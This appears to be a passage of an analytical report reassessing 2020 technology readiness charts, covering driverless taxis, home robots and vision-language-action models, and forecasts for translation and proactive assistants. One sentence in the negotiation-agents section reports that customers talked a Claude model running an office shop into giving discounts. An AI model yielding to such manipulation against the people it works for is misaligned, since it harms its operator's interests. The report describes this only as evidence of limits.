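Waymo removed the driver in one small area and then added places. Tesla first sold software that works almost anywhere under supervision, then began trying to remove the supervisor. The two companies are expanding the car's responsibility and the conditions it can handle in opposite orders, and neither can infer much from the other's progress about how much work it has left.

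Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. That November, eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported that the service still used human drivers. Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without an employee on board in January 2026. By then it had sold driver assistance to a very large number of people, which suggests that wide use of driver assistance does not quickly lead to permission for cars to drive unsupervised. METR's finding that the time horizon of Tesla's software doubled only about every 20 months also supports this.

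Chinese companies have mostly followed Waymo's approach. Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo had reported that April. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis. Since several companies in two countries have succeeded, driverless taxis probably don't depend on one company's secret method.

Deployment can reverse quickly, as it did at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over to reach a safe state, dragging her about six metres and making her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials believed the company had withheld footage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business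 in December 2024.

### How safe the driverless cars are

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares crash rates on Waymo's driverless trips up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers on the same types of road in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
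|---|---|
| Any that caused a suspected serious injury or death | 85% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% |

None of the eleven crash types in the study was significantly more common with Waymo. The confidence interval for intersections ran from 87% to 99%, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The figure for serious injuries is much less precise because such crashes are rare.

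The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check their crash data, which came from reports that companies must file with the federal government. A greater limitation is where and when the cars drove. The study ended before Waymo opened freeways to the public, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than people at high speed. Waymo could also suspend its service in bad weather, while the human drivers had to deal with it.

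Later figures from the company look similar. Waymo (2026) claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the advantage has held as the fleet has grown. In California, the rate of all collisions, however minor, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard notes that this was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data.

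Deaths are harder to compare because, as with side effects in Utah's acne pilot, a short clean record rules out only fairly common harms. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with about 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and more if anyone had died. Waymo passed 300 million driverless miles in October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). In 2020, no company could have come close to demonstrating a lower death rate with road data.

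### Why level 4 overtook level 3

The Commission's charts put level 3 before level 4, but driverless taxis (level 4) have spread much further than private cars that let their drivers look away (level 3).

Audi presented a level 3 system for traffic jams in 2017 but never managed to sell it. Honda's approved system went into only 100 leased cars in Japan. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022 and later brought it to parts of the United States, but in early 2026 it left the feature out of its updated S-Class. The California State Assembly records one company with a permit to deploy a level 3 car in the state.

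The law was at first the main obstacle to selling cars that let the driver look away from the road. The United Nations adopted its first rules for these cars in 2020, with a limit of 60 km/h. But sales stayed low after the rules changed, probably because the product was not very useful. The buyer pays for extra sensors but may look away only on certain roads in good conditions, and must stay ready to take over.

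A level 4 taxi brings a larger saving because it needs no driver. The operator can also choose the streets, service the cars every day, call in remote help and spread the cost of the sensors over many passengers. A private buyer expects to take a car anywhere, so a small domain costs the manufacturer far more in lost sales than it costs a taxi company. Both levels now have products at TRL 9 in narrow domains, but level 3 cars hardly sell, while level 4 taxis carry hundreds of thousands of people a week.

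### Why the cars missed 2020

In the years before the first edition, newspapers promised that everyone would be a permanent back-seat driver by 2020. Toyota was aiming for self-driving cars by that year, and Honda for highly automated driving on freeways. These promises varied in ambition. A car that could take anyone anywhere would have needed level 5. Honda got part of the way to its target in 2020, when its level 3 system was approved for traffic jams.

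Rules explain part of the delay, but they have usually held up driverless taxis for only months. Arizona allowed Waymo to carry passengers in 2020. In California, one agency approved a larger operating domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, gave its approval almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). Waymo had planned to open in London in September 2026, but no permit had been issued by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026).

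California's rules also applied to Waymo's competitors, most of which got much less far. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a high of 58, six have received permits to test without one, and only Waymo can deploy driverless cars. The state's April 2026 regulations require makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles at each stage, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Driving that distance without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles, so a company that is ready for the public should meet this requirement easily.

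Money has mattered more in deciding which companies could continue. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. If Waymo accounted for half of that loss, it lost about $20 per driverless mile, including development spending. It could afford such losses because it raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. But a shortage of money can't explain why Waymo itself took so long.

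The better explanation is the engineering needed for rare situations. A car may drive on ordinary streets for years before it encounters a police car blocking every lane. If a hazard occurs once in a million miles, Waymo's fleet now encounters it about 50 times a quarter. A test fleet that drove a million miles a year would encounter it about once a year, which would give its engineers little data. Engineers then have to fix the software without making it worse in other situations, and gather enough miles to show that the fix worked.

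This explanation does not fit the signs of a research gap well. Companies have sold or operated many intermediate products, and results have improved with more driving. Deep learning made it much easier for computers to interpret camera images, but that advance came before most of the promises and probably encouraged them. The software changed a great deal between the first driverless rides in Phoenix and the service in 15 cities, but no new discovery came between them.

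The last row of the redrawn scale may still require a new method. Waymo prepares its service one area at a time, and even at the rate of its busy week in October, it would take more than 200 years to cover the contiguous United States. It could take less time, since most of that land has few roads and expansion could speed up. But to work anywhere a typical driver would go, a car has to handle roads its makers never prepared it for, and success in a growing list of cities is only indirect evidence that it can.

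## Home robots from vacuum cleaners to general housework

A robot that does housework has to touch nearly everything in the home, including objects that bend, slip and break, whereas a driverless car has to avoid touching things. Robot vacuum cleaners avoid most of the difficulty of handling such objects, which helps explain why they became common twenty years ago and laundry-folding robots did not.

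### The three levels

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues divided home cleaning robots into three levels of generality.

| Level | Examples | TRL in 2020 and 2022 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cleaning task without handling objects | Vacuuming, mopping, cleaning windows or pools | 9 | Many products |
| One task that involves handling varied objects | Folding laundry, ironing, moving ornaments and putting them back | 3 | Prototypes for folding and ironing, but not yet for making beds |
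| General cleaning by one robot | Many different chores | 1 | Nothing to justify a higher rating |

The 2022 edition also kept almost all the text. The papers on folding that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite in it are from 2011 and 2012.

The rating of TRL 3 for the middle level may be too low. TRL 3 requires only experiments on separate parts of an idea, and the evidence cited included prototypes of whole machines. A rating of 5 would have reduced the largest drop from 6 points to 4, though the drop would still have been from a common product to a prototype.

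The definitions do not require a robot at the top level to look like a person, but it must follow its instructions without anyone controlling it, either on the spot or remotely.

### Why handling objects is harder than moving around them

A robot vacuum cleaner has to locate walls, stairs and furniture. If it bumps into a chair leg, it can turn round and carry on. A robot that picks up a cup has to make contact on purpose, in the right place and with the right force.

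The right force depends on things a camera can't measure. If two fingers squeeze an object of mass *m* from the sides, friction holds it up only when each finger presses with a force of at least

F = *mg* / (2μ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. A 300-gram glass needs about 3 newtons per finger if μ is 0.5, but more than 7 if the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2. A robot that always squeezes hard enough for the wet glass may crush something more delicate. This is one reason to give a robot a sense of touch. According to Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, the hands of 1X's NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, have touch sensors and can control their force, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

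Soft objects add another problem. A robot needs only six numbers to describe where a mug is and which way it is facing, but it needs far more to describe the shape of a crumpled shirt, which changes as soon as the robot pulls on it.

The robot also has to determine how to pick up each object and where to put it. Physical Intelligence's company post *π0.5* (2025) gives the example of picking up a spoon by its handle and a plate by its edge, even when both are in a pile of dirty dishes. Shoes belong in the closet, not on the bed. Every home has different objects in different places, so a robot can't simply memorise them.

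Training data could help with all of this, but there is little of it. The internet contains vast amounts of text and pictures, but very few recordings of the forces and joint movements involved in making a bed. Companies have to make these recordings themselves, usually by having people operate robots.

Mistakes are also more serious in general housework. A robot vacuum cleaner that misses a patch of floor can clean it the next day. A household robot that handled 50 objects a day and dropped one in a thousand would drop something every 20 days on average, and some of those things would break.

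Warehouse robots also started by moving around and only later began to handle things. In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated robots that carry shelves through specially adapted warehouses at TRL 9, robots that find their own way through ordinary warehouses at 7–9, and robots that pick up and pack goods at 5–8. As on the home chart, the ratings fall between moving around and handling objects, but the fall is much smaller. Warehouses can standardise boxes and attach visual markers to them, and the robots that picked up a random mixture of objects were less mature. So the difficulty of handling objects depends on the setting, and in homes much of it comes from variety.

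### Whether vacuum cleaners paid for the next step

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues hoped that the vacuum cleaner industry would pay for work on more general robots, but they thought the middle level of generality would need innovations before the top level could progress much.

The home robot industry grew, but iRobot, its best-known company, did not use that growth to build a more general robot. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 and later lost market share to Chinese competitors. Amazon agreed to buy the company in 2022 but abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators objected. In December 2025, iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan that gave ownership to Picea, its Chinese manufacturer.

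Competition may explain why so little of the money went towards handling objects. People who buy a vacuum cleaner compare how well it cleans, how often it gets stuck and what it costs. A company that spent heavily on robot arms would have had to charge more for a vacuum that cleaned no better, or earn less on each sale. A company with a profitable product at one level can afford to work on the next level but may not have a reason to.

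Roborock's Saros Z70, a robot vacuum that went on sale in 2025, has a folding arm that can move light things such as socks out of its way. The arm can lift up to about 300 grams, less than most dinner plates weigh. This is the kind of intermediate product that the Commission described, but it arrived more than twenty years after the Roomba.

Much of the work on general robots is paid for by investors rather than by vacuum cleaner customers. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops AI models for robots, was in talks in October 2026 to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. The technology these investors are funding grew out of language models rather than the home robot industry, though vacuum cleaners may have helped indirectly by showing that people will let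 a robot into their homes.

### How vision-language-action models work

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and produces text. For example, it can answer a question about a photograph of a kitchen. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends this by also producing movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is a well-documented example.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a robot with a wheeled base, two arms with simple grippers, and four cameras. Write *o* for what the robot observes, meaning its camera images and the positions of its joints, and *ℓ* for the instruction, such as "clean the bedroom". The model first writes itself a smaller task *s*, such as "pick up the pillow", and then chooses movements *a* for that task. The probability of a given pair is

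P(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = P(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*) × P(*a* | *o*, *s*).

The last factor does not include the original instruction. Once the model has chosen to pick up the pillow, its movement does not depend on whether the person asked for a clean bedroom or a made bed. This lets the model learn the two parts from different sources. Web images and captions help it choose a sensible next task, while recordings of other robots help it carry the task out.

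The model learns movements by imitation. It sees what a robot's cameras recorded during a demonstration and learns to make the demonstrated movement probable. To produce smooth movements, it uses a method called flow matching. During training, the program mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω*,

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*,

where *τ* is between 0 and 1, and the model learns to predict the difference *ω* − *a* from the mixture. When the robot is working, the model starts from pure noise and removes a tenth of the predicted difference in each of ten steps, which leaves a usable movement.

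Each result from the model covers one second of movement and contains 50 sets of target positions and speeds. Each set has 18 or 19 numbers, so a result has at least 900. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets. Unlike many older robots, the robot has no separate program to plan a path or check for collisions.

Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing household tasks, in about 100 homes. OpenAI's Whisper, by comparison, learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than these mobile robots, including robot arms fixed in place in other homes, robots in laboratories, and pictures from the web. In the second phase, people also talked the robot through chores step by step.

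### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. It had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, tasks that mostly took two to five minutes. The researchers ran ten trials of each task and scored the share of steps the robot completed, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%. They report that π0.5 succeeded consistently in all three homes.

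They ran more controlled tests in mock kitchens and bedrooms. In one, they trained versions of the model on the same amount of data, drawn from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a model that had also trained on the test rooms, which suggests that being in an unfamiliar room barely hurt its performance on these tasks.

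In another test, the robot had to move named objects of a kind absent from its robot training data. Physical Intelligence published success rates for versions of the model trained without one source of data.

| Training data | Success with unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|
| Everything | 94% |
| Without web data | 74% |
| Without robots in laboratories | 49% |
| Without fixed robot arms in other homes | 31% |

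The full model did worse with familiar kinds of object (83%) than with new ones, so the two sets of tests were probably not equally difficult. The differences within the table are still large. Web data helped the robot to recognise new objects, and data from other robots helped even more, although those robots had different bodies.

These experiments also come close to testing whether the new method mattered or only the new data. When Black and colleagues trained a model only on recordings from mobile robots, it did significantly worse, even if some of the recordings came from the test rooms. Learning from a mixture of sources allowed the full model to do well with a modest amount of household data. Collecting more examples of the exact task would probably have been a slow way to reach the same level.

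The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. It also had little memory, which would be a problem for chores that involve several rooms.

Success rates on individual steps can make a robot look more useful than it is. If a robot puts away each object correctly 94% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will clear a table of ten objects without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

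A later model could combine skills it had learned separately. Physical Intelligence's post *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. After some false starts, the robot did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot got better at doing the task on its own. When they searched the training data for anything similar, they found only two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in a home and some recordings of a different robot from a public collection.

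π0.7 could also fold T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that had no folding examples in the training data. The Decoder gives its success rate as 80%. According to Physical Intelligence, that was as good as human operators who had folded shirts with the original, smaller robot and were trying the industrial arms for the first time. They had an average of 375 hours' experience of operating robots. Being as good as an expert's first attempt is impressive for a robot, but it is a low standard for a household, where the alternative is a person folding the shirts by hand.

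The same model matched versions that the company had trained specifically to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes. The Commission's chart puts single-task machines below general ones, but a company has less reason to develop a specialist first if a general model does each task as well. Similarly, driverless taxis have spread further than the level 3 cars that were supposed to precede them.

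Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, ran the largest test. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots with Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had not trained the robots further for them.

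Without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, the success rate was only 9%. The large improvement from adding more data of the right kind suggests that the method had not reached its limit. It could still reach one later, and LeCun thinks robots will need a completely new kind of AI system.

A success rate of 56% is still far too low for a product. If a household asked for all three chores, and the results were independent, the robot would complete all of them about 18% of the time. To reach 99% on a single chore, Figure would have to cut failures by a factor of 44, which means halving them about five and a half times. That would take just under two years if failures halved every four months, and about five and a half years if they halved every year. These are Figure's own results, and rented homes may be tidier than homes with children and pets, so the current success rate in ordinary homes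 could be lower than 56%.

### What households can buy

NEO is the clearest test of whether such robots have become products. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, sells it for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that it was due to reach American homes at the end of 2026, but *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) describes it as already shipping.

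However, people do some of the robot's work. Mielnik wrote that operators would control it at first because it couldn't yet work entirely on its own, and that this had raised privacy concerns. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual reality headset.

It is unclear how many NEOs are in people's homes and how much of their work remote operators do. The operators' share matters more for judging how ready the robot is. If an operator does nearly everything, the customer is in effect paying for a remote cleaner who works through an expensive robot, whereas a robot that needs an operator only once a week is close to autonomous. Independent reviews over several months would help to establish how much the operators do, since a company can choose which chores to show in a video.

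The share of the work done by operators also affects whether the business can be profitable. If a robot works two hours a day and an operator costs $15 an hour, full remote control would cost about $900 a month, which is more than the rent. If operators did about 55% of the work, their wages would use up the entire rent, leaving nothing to pay for the robot. At 10%, they would cost $90 a month. Starting with operators may still be sensible, because each hour they work can produce training data from a real home.

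The wider market for humanoid robots is also less developed than sales suggest. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year. Zhou thinks only a few thousand were working and that customers had bought most of the others for entertainment.

Even in industry, where objects and rooms vary less, few humanoids are at work. Agility Robotics, the first company in the United States to go public purely as a humanoid maker, sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $174,362. Nexithon Technologies counts nine facilities that have committed to using Agility's robots, but only one deployment that a customer has confirmed. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, due to start shipping in 2027, but the buyer is a related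 party. The order works out to $300,000 per robot, perhaps including services, which is fifteen times the price of a NEO.

Price alone doesn't seem to keep general robots out of homes, since many families spend $20,000 on a car. Rules have not stopped 1X from taking orders. The larger obstacle is that the robots can't yet work reliably without help. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced that outside companies could use its latest models, calls deploying robots "challenging". Those companies upload their own data and adapt a model to their task, so the models don't yet work everywhere without adaptation.

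### Ratings for December 2026

The ratings below are tentative. They use the Commission's three levels, plus one for a vacuum cleaner that can also move a few objects.

| Level | 2020 and 2022 | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task without handling objects | 9 | 9 | Robot vacuum cleaners remain ordinary products |
| Vacuuming and moving light objects | Not rated | 9 | Roborock sells a vacuum cleaner with an arm |
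| One task that involves handling varied objects | 3 | 6–7 | Prototypes have put away dishes and laundry in real homes |
| General cleaning by one robot | 1 | 5–6 | Prototypes do several chores in unfamiliar homes, but often fail |

NEO's sales do not raise the last rating to 9, because the Commission's definition excludes work that a remote operator controls. A NEO that did most chores by itself for ordinary customers would justify a higher rating. The 5–6 could also be too high, because the tests covered a handful of chores and nobody has settled how many a robot must do to count as a general cleaner. Cleaning a bathroom or looking after a kitchen all day might still rate a 3 or 4.

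Even so, the step is much less steep. The largest drop between midpoints has shrunk from 6 in 2020 to 2.5 now because prototypes at the two broad levels have improved so much. Adding the vacuum cleaner with an arm as a level did not reduce the drop, since that level is already at TRL 9.

New intermediate products have therefore not made the step more gradual so far. Robots that handle varied objects went from laboratory experiments to trials in homes without first creating a large market for laundry folders or bed makers. Companies had tried to build such a market, but Seven Dreamers, the Japanese maker of a laundry-folding cabinet called Laundroid, went bankrupt in 2019. Such failures, followed by rapid progress once researchers had vision-language-action models, suggest that part of the original step was a research gap. Results have since kept improving with more varied data, so the remaining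 problem looks more like reliability, though robots may still need better memory or a better sense of touch.

The remaining drop on the chart is small but could take a long time. Waymo's cars were carrying passengers without a driver in 2020, but the company still needed years to reach 15 cities. A household robot has the advantage that it can start with laundry, where a mistake does little harm, while its owner continues to handle the glassware.

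## What the charts forecast and how the forecasts fared

In 2020, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues counted self-driving cars among the promising technologies and home robots among those with a long way to go. Six years later, the top rating for home robots has risen more than the top rating for self-driving cars. Two technologies are too few to show whether the charts are useful for forecasting, but the authors sorted seven others in the same way.

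### Reading one chart and comparing several

The simpler of the two methods is to look at the shape of a single chart. A steep fall suggests a long wait for fundamental research, while a flatter curve suggests smoother progress.

The authors saw a problem with this rule. If a curve is flat but no level has reached TRL 9, nobody is selling anything yet, so there is no industry to pay for further research. They treated self-driving cars as a partial exception, since car manufacturers were already rich from selling ordinary cars.

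The 2022 edition also changed what "promising" means. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues added in brackets that the flatter technologies are closer to being general-purpose. This describes how general a technology already is, and one that is nearly general-purpose can still progress slowly. But their chapter on the future kept the original claim about long waits.

The forecasts rarely included dates, so it is hard to say when a "long" wait has turned out to be short. One exception is the forecast for drones that do simple maintenance or press sensors against a structure, which were rated at TRL 7 in 2022 and expected to reach TRL 9 in three to five years. That forecast looks about right, since the Swiss company Voliro already supplies drones for contact inspection.

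The other method is to draw the curves for several dates on one chart and see how they shift. The authors did this only for virtual assistants and called it a simple exercise.

### Virtual assistants in 2000, 2010 and 2020

The narrowest level covers typed questions in one domain. Researchers had demonstrated such systems by the early 1990s, including one that answered questions about Unix. The next level covers spoken questions on many subjects. The broadest requires an assistant that learns a user's routines, anticipates their needs and can talk about anything.

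| Level | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken questions on many subjects | 1–3 | 3–7 | 7–9 |
| Open-ended and proactive | Hardly on the research agenda | Hardly on the research agenda | 1–3 |

In the 1990s, personal computers could take dictation but could not answer questions. IBM's Simon, a phone from 1994, could send emails and keep a calendar, but only through menus. Google launched a voice search in 2002 that did the processing in Google's data centres and used data from billions of searches to improve its guesses about what people had said. IBM built and tested prototypes of its quiz program Watson between 2007 and 2010. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon followed within three years.

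The steep part of the curve therefore moved one level to the right in twenty years. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues think comparing whole curves is more robust than following a single point. Someone who tracked only smartphone ownership would have concluded that progress stopped when nearly everyone had one, although phones kept gaining new uses.

We can roughly estimate a date from the overlay's midpoints, though TRLs are not evenly spaced. The middle level rose from 2 to 5 to 8, or three points a decade. If the broadest level followed the same path from its midpoint of 2 in 2020, it would reach 8 in 2040.

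The authors did not do this calculation, and they were more optimistic. They wrote that the broadest level might be rising quickly because companies were investing heavily and ordinary assistants were widespread. Their two methods therefore gave different forecasts for the same technology. The first method should have forecast a long wait, because the 2020 curve fell from a midpoint of 8 to a midpoint of 2, as steeply as the curve for home robots.

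### A scorecard for the nine charts

The table compares the top level of each chart in 2020 with an estimate for December 2026. Like the original charts, the new ratings use the best example anywhere within a level. The ranges allow for doubt about whether an example belongs in that level.

| Technology | Shape in 2020 | What the top level requires | 2020 | December 2026 | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
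| Recommender systems | Flatter | Suggesting new products or content that someone should create | 2–4 | 7–9 | +5 |
| Face recognition | Flatter | Any light, angle or camera, and all kinds of people | 1–3 | 7–9 | +6 |
| Transport scheduling | Flatter | One system that can take in any kind of transport | 3–7 | 5–7 | +1 |
| Self-driving cars | Flatter | Driving anywhere without human attention | 1–3 | 2–4 | +1 |
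| Expert systems | Steep | Broad knowledge, common sense and awareness of limits | 1 | 7–9 | +7 |
| Learning by demonstration | Steep | Learning a task in any domain from very few examples | 2 | 6–8 | +5 |
| Text recognition | Steep | Reading ancient or damaged text that defeats experts | 2–6 | 5–8 | +2.5 |
| Home cleaning robots | Steep | Many different chores by one robot | 1 | 5–6 | +4.5 |
| Negotiation agents | Steep | Bargaining with people and programs that bluff, form alliances or change their goals | 1–3 | 5–7 | +4 |

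The ratings for cars and home robots come from the evidence on Waymo and on trials in unfamiliar homes. The rating for expert systems includes language models because they serve the same purpose.

**Recommender systems.** In 2020, the evidence for the top level was a handful of research papers on generating menus, music and simple fashion designs. Advertising platforms now use the idea commercially, generating new versions of an advertisement and learning which ones people respond to, though making another version of an advertisement is easier than noticing that a product is missing from the market. Some of the gain is also due to the 2020 rating being too low, since the clothing retailer Stitch Fix was selling garments based on an algorithm's design suggestions by 2017, but the authors cited the company only as an example of the lowest level. They put recommenders on the promising list even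 though they also cited researchers who thought the field was stagnating because its results were hard to reproduce and it had no standard tests.

**Face recognition.** The authors cited accuracy as low as 30% to 50% on some partial faces. Police in London now use live face recognition on the street, where people do not pose for the camera. The rating is a range because it is harder to confirm that the technology meets the requirement to work equally well for everyone.

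**Transport scheduling.** Every scheduling product that the authors found was built for one kind of transport. Lorry timetables have to allow for road traffic, for example, and flight timetables for winds and connections at hub airports. Language models can now turn a written list of such constraints into a program for a general mathematical solver, which makes it easier to set up a scheduler for a new setting. But this is still some way from a system that plans a city's trains, buses and metro together and adjusts them for a football match. This rating is the least certain in the table.

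**Text recognition.** In February 2024, three students won the main prize in the Vesuvius Challenge for recovering more than 2,000 characters from a papyrus scroll that the eruption of AD 79 had turned to charcoal. Nobody could unroll the scroll to read it, so their software looked for traces of ink in X-ray scans, but each scroll still takes a lot of specialist work. The authors called the curve for text recognition steep, but a few pages later they listed it with face recognition and self-driving cars as a technology that could bring massive change in the short or medium term. The 2022 edition dropped that list.

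**Negotiation agents.** The authors expected the top level to take a long time. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them, and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Walmart has used Pactum's software to agree terms with suppliers, but the software bargains over only a few terms, within limits Walmart sets. Less controlled settings are harder. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small office shop in 2025, customers talked it into giving discounts.

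### Whether the flat charts moved faster

The top levels rose by an average of 3.3 points on the four flatter charts and 4.6 points on the five steep ones. The two groups ended up close together, with average midpoints of 6.3 and 6.6.

This is far too little evidence to show that steep charts move *faster*, because a difference of this size could easily be chance. Of the 126 ways to pick four of the nine technologies, 27 (21%) produce a group that gained no more in total than the flatter group did.

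The difference between the steep and flatter groups also depends on a single decision about how to define expert systems. If we define them by their method, chains of rules, the top level has hardly moved from TRL 1, and the steep group's average gain falls to 3.2, almost exactly the same as the flatter group's.

Hindsight also affects the comparison. Anyone rating these technologies in 2026 already knows which ones became famous and can easily find a product that seems to fit a given level. The 2020 ratings came from the authors and a panel, who discussed the evidence, but the new ratings did not go through a panel. In a fairer test, specialists would rate both years without knowing how the authors had sorted the charts.

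The steep charts also had slightly more room to rise, since their midpoints in 2020 averaged 2 and those of the flatter charts averaged 3. But that difference can't explain why self-driving cars gained one point and face recognition gained six, since both started from a midpoint of 2.

The method did better on one more case, from the second edition. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues added image and sound generation to the promising list. They rated its top level, creative work outside the examples a system had trained on, at TRL 2 to 6, and cited OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as research. Several image generators opened to the public later in 2022. If we rate that level at 9 now, it has gained five points, which raises the flatter group's average to only 3.6.

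So the shape of a curve is of little use for predicting the speed of progress, at least over six years. It was more useful for identifying where the remaining difficulty was. The curve for cars dropped most just before the level with no limits on where they can drive, and nobody has reached that level yet.

### Learning any task from a demonstration

A more specific forecast concerned programs that learn by watching. It covered only simple, discrete actions, such as those in a video game or a spreadsheet, which excluded robots. Its best example at the middle level was Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that works out a formula from one or two completed cells. Flash Fill relies on a small programming language that its designers built for that purpose, and each new domain needed another one.

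The top level required a single program to learn tasks in a sales office as easily as in a newsroom. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated this at TRL 2. They did not expect it to reach TRL 9 in the near term, because it might depend on symbolic representations of knowledge and because researchers had been trying for decades. The 2022 edition repeated the forecast word for word.

Neither reason held up well. GPT-3, which was already out, could often learn a new text task from a few examples in its prompt. Language models can also write ordinary code, so nobody has to design a separate language for each domain. Microsoft and Anthropic have since released tools that let someone record a task on a computer and ask a model to repeat it.

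The forecast was still not plainly wrong. The paper required a program to repeat the task *reliably*, and agents' results still vary from one run to the next, which is why the new rating is 6–8. The paper also did not define "near-term", and if it meant two years, the forecast was right. But anyone who read the steep curve as a reason to ignore the problem for a decade would have been badly misled.

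### Translation without limits

The forecast for machine translation was stronger. The top level is high-quality, fully automatic translation of any kind of text, which the authors rated at TRL 1 and called a "utopia" in the short or medium term. Their main example was literature, because translation programs could not use context, choose between near-synonyms or handle metaphor and humour.

Language models can take in a long passage at once, which helps with all of these. In November 2025, Amazon began offering machine translation to authors who self-publish e-books, so literary translation by machine is now a product. A reasonable rating for the top level is 7–9, and the forecast failed within six years.

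How badly the forecast failed depends on what counts as high quality. A reader may be happy with a machine-translated thriller, while a publisher would still want a person to check a poem or a contract. Darwiche's warning about relaxed standards also applies, and languages with little written text remain harder to translate. These are reasons to choose a rating of 7 over 9, but they don't bring it close to 1.

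The same general models improved translation of both specialised texts and literature, which the chart did not indicate would happen. It placed high-quality translation in a restricted domain at TRL 1 to 3, so readers would naturally have expected engineers to manage legal or technical texts first and literature much later.

### Dots and Muse

An open-ended, proactive assistant was at TRL 1 to 3 in both editions. Two large companies released one in September 2026.

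Meta launched Muse on 8 September. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a personal agent that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas proactively. OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. It can suggest or complete the next step in a project, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions.

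This is close to the Commission's definition, which requires user modelling, routine learning and anticipation. The definition does not require an assistant to act without permission, so asking for approval does not disqualify a Dot.

People are using these products, though the reported numbers need careful reading. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said about a quarter of those people were using it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million.

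The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week, but only a little over 3 million gave it a prompt. The other million or so may have been reading or approving something that Muse had started by itself. If so, they were using the ability that the Commission had placed at the laboratory stage.

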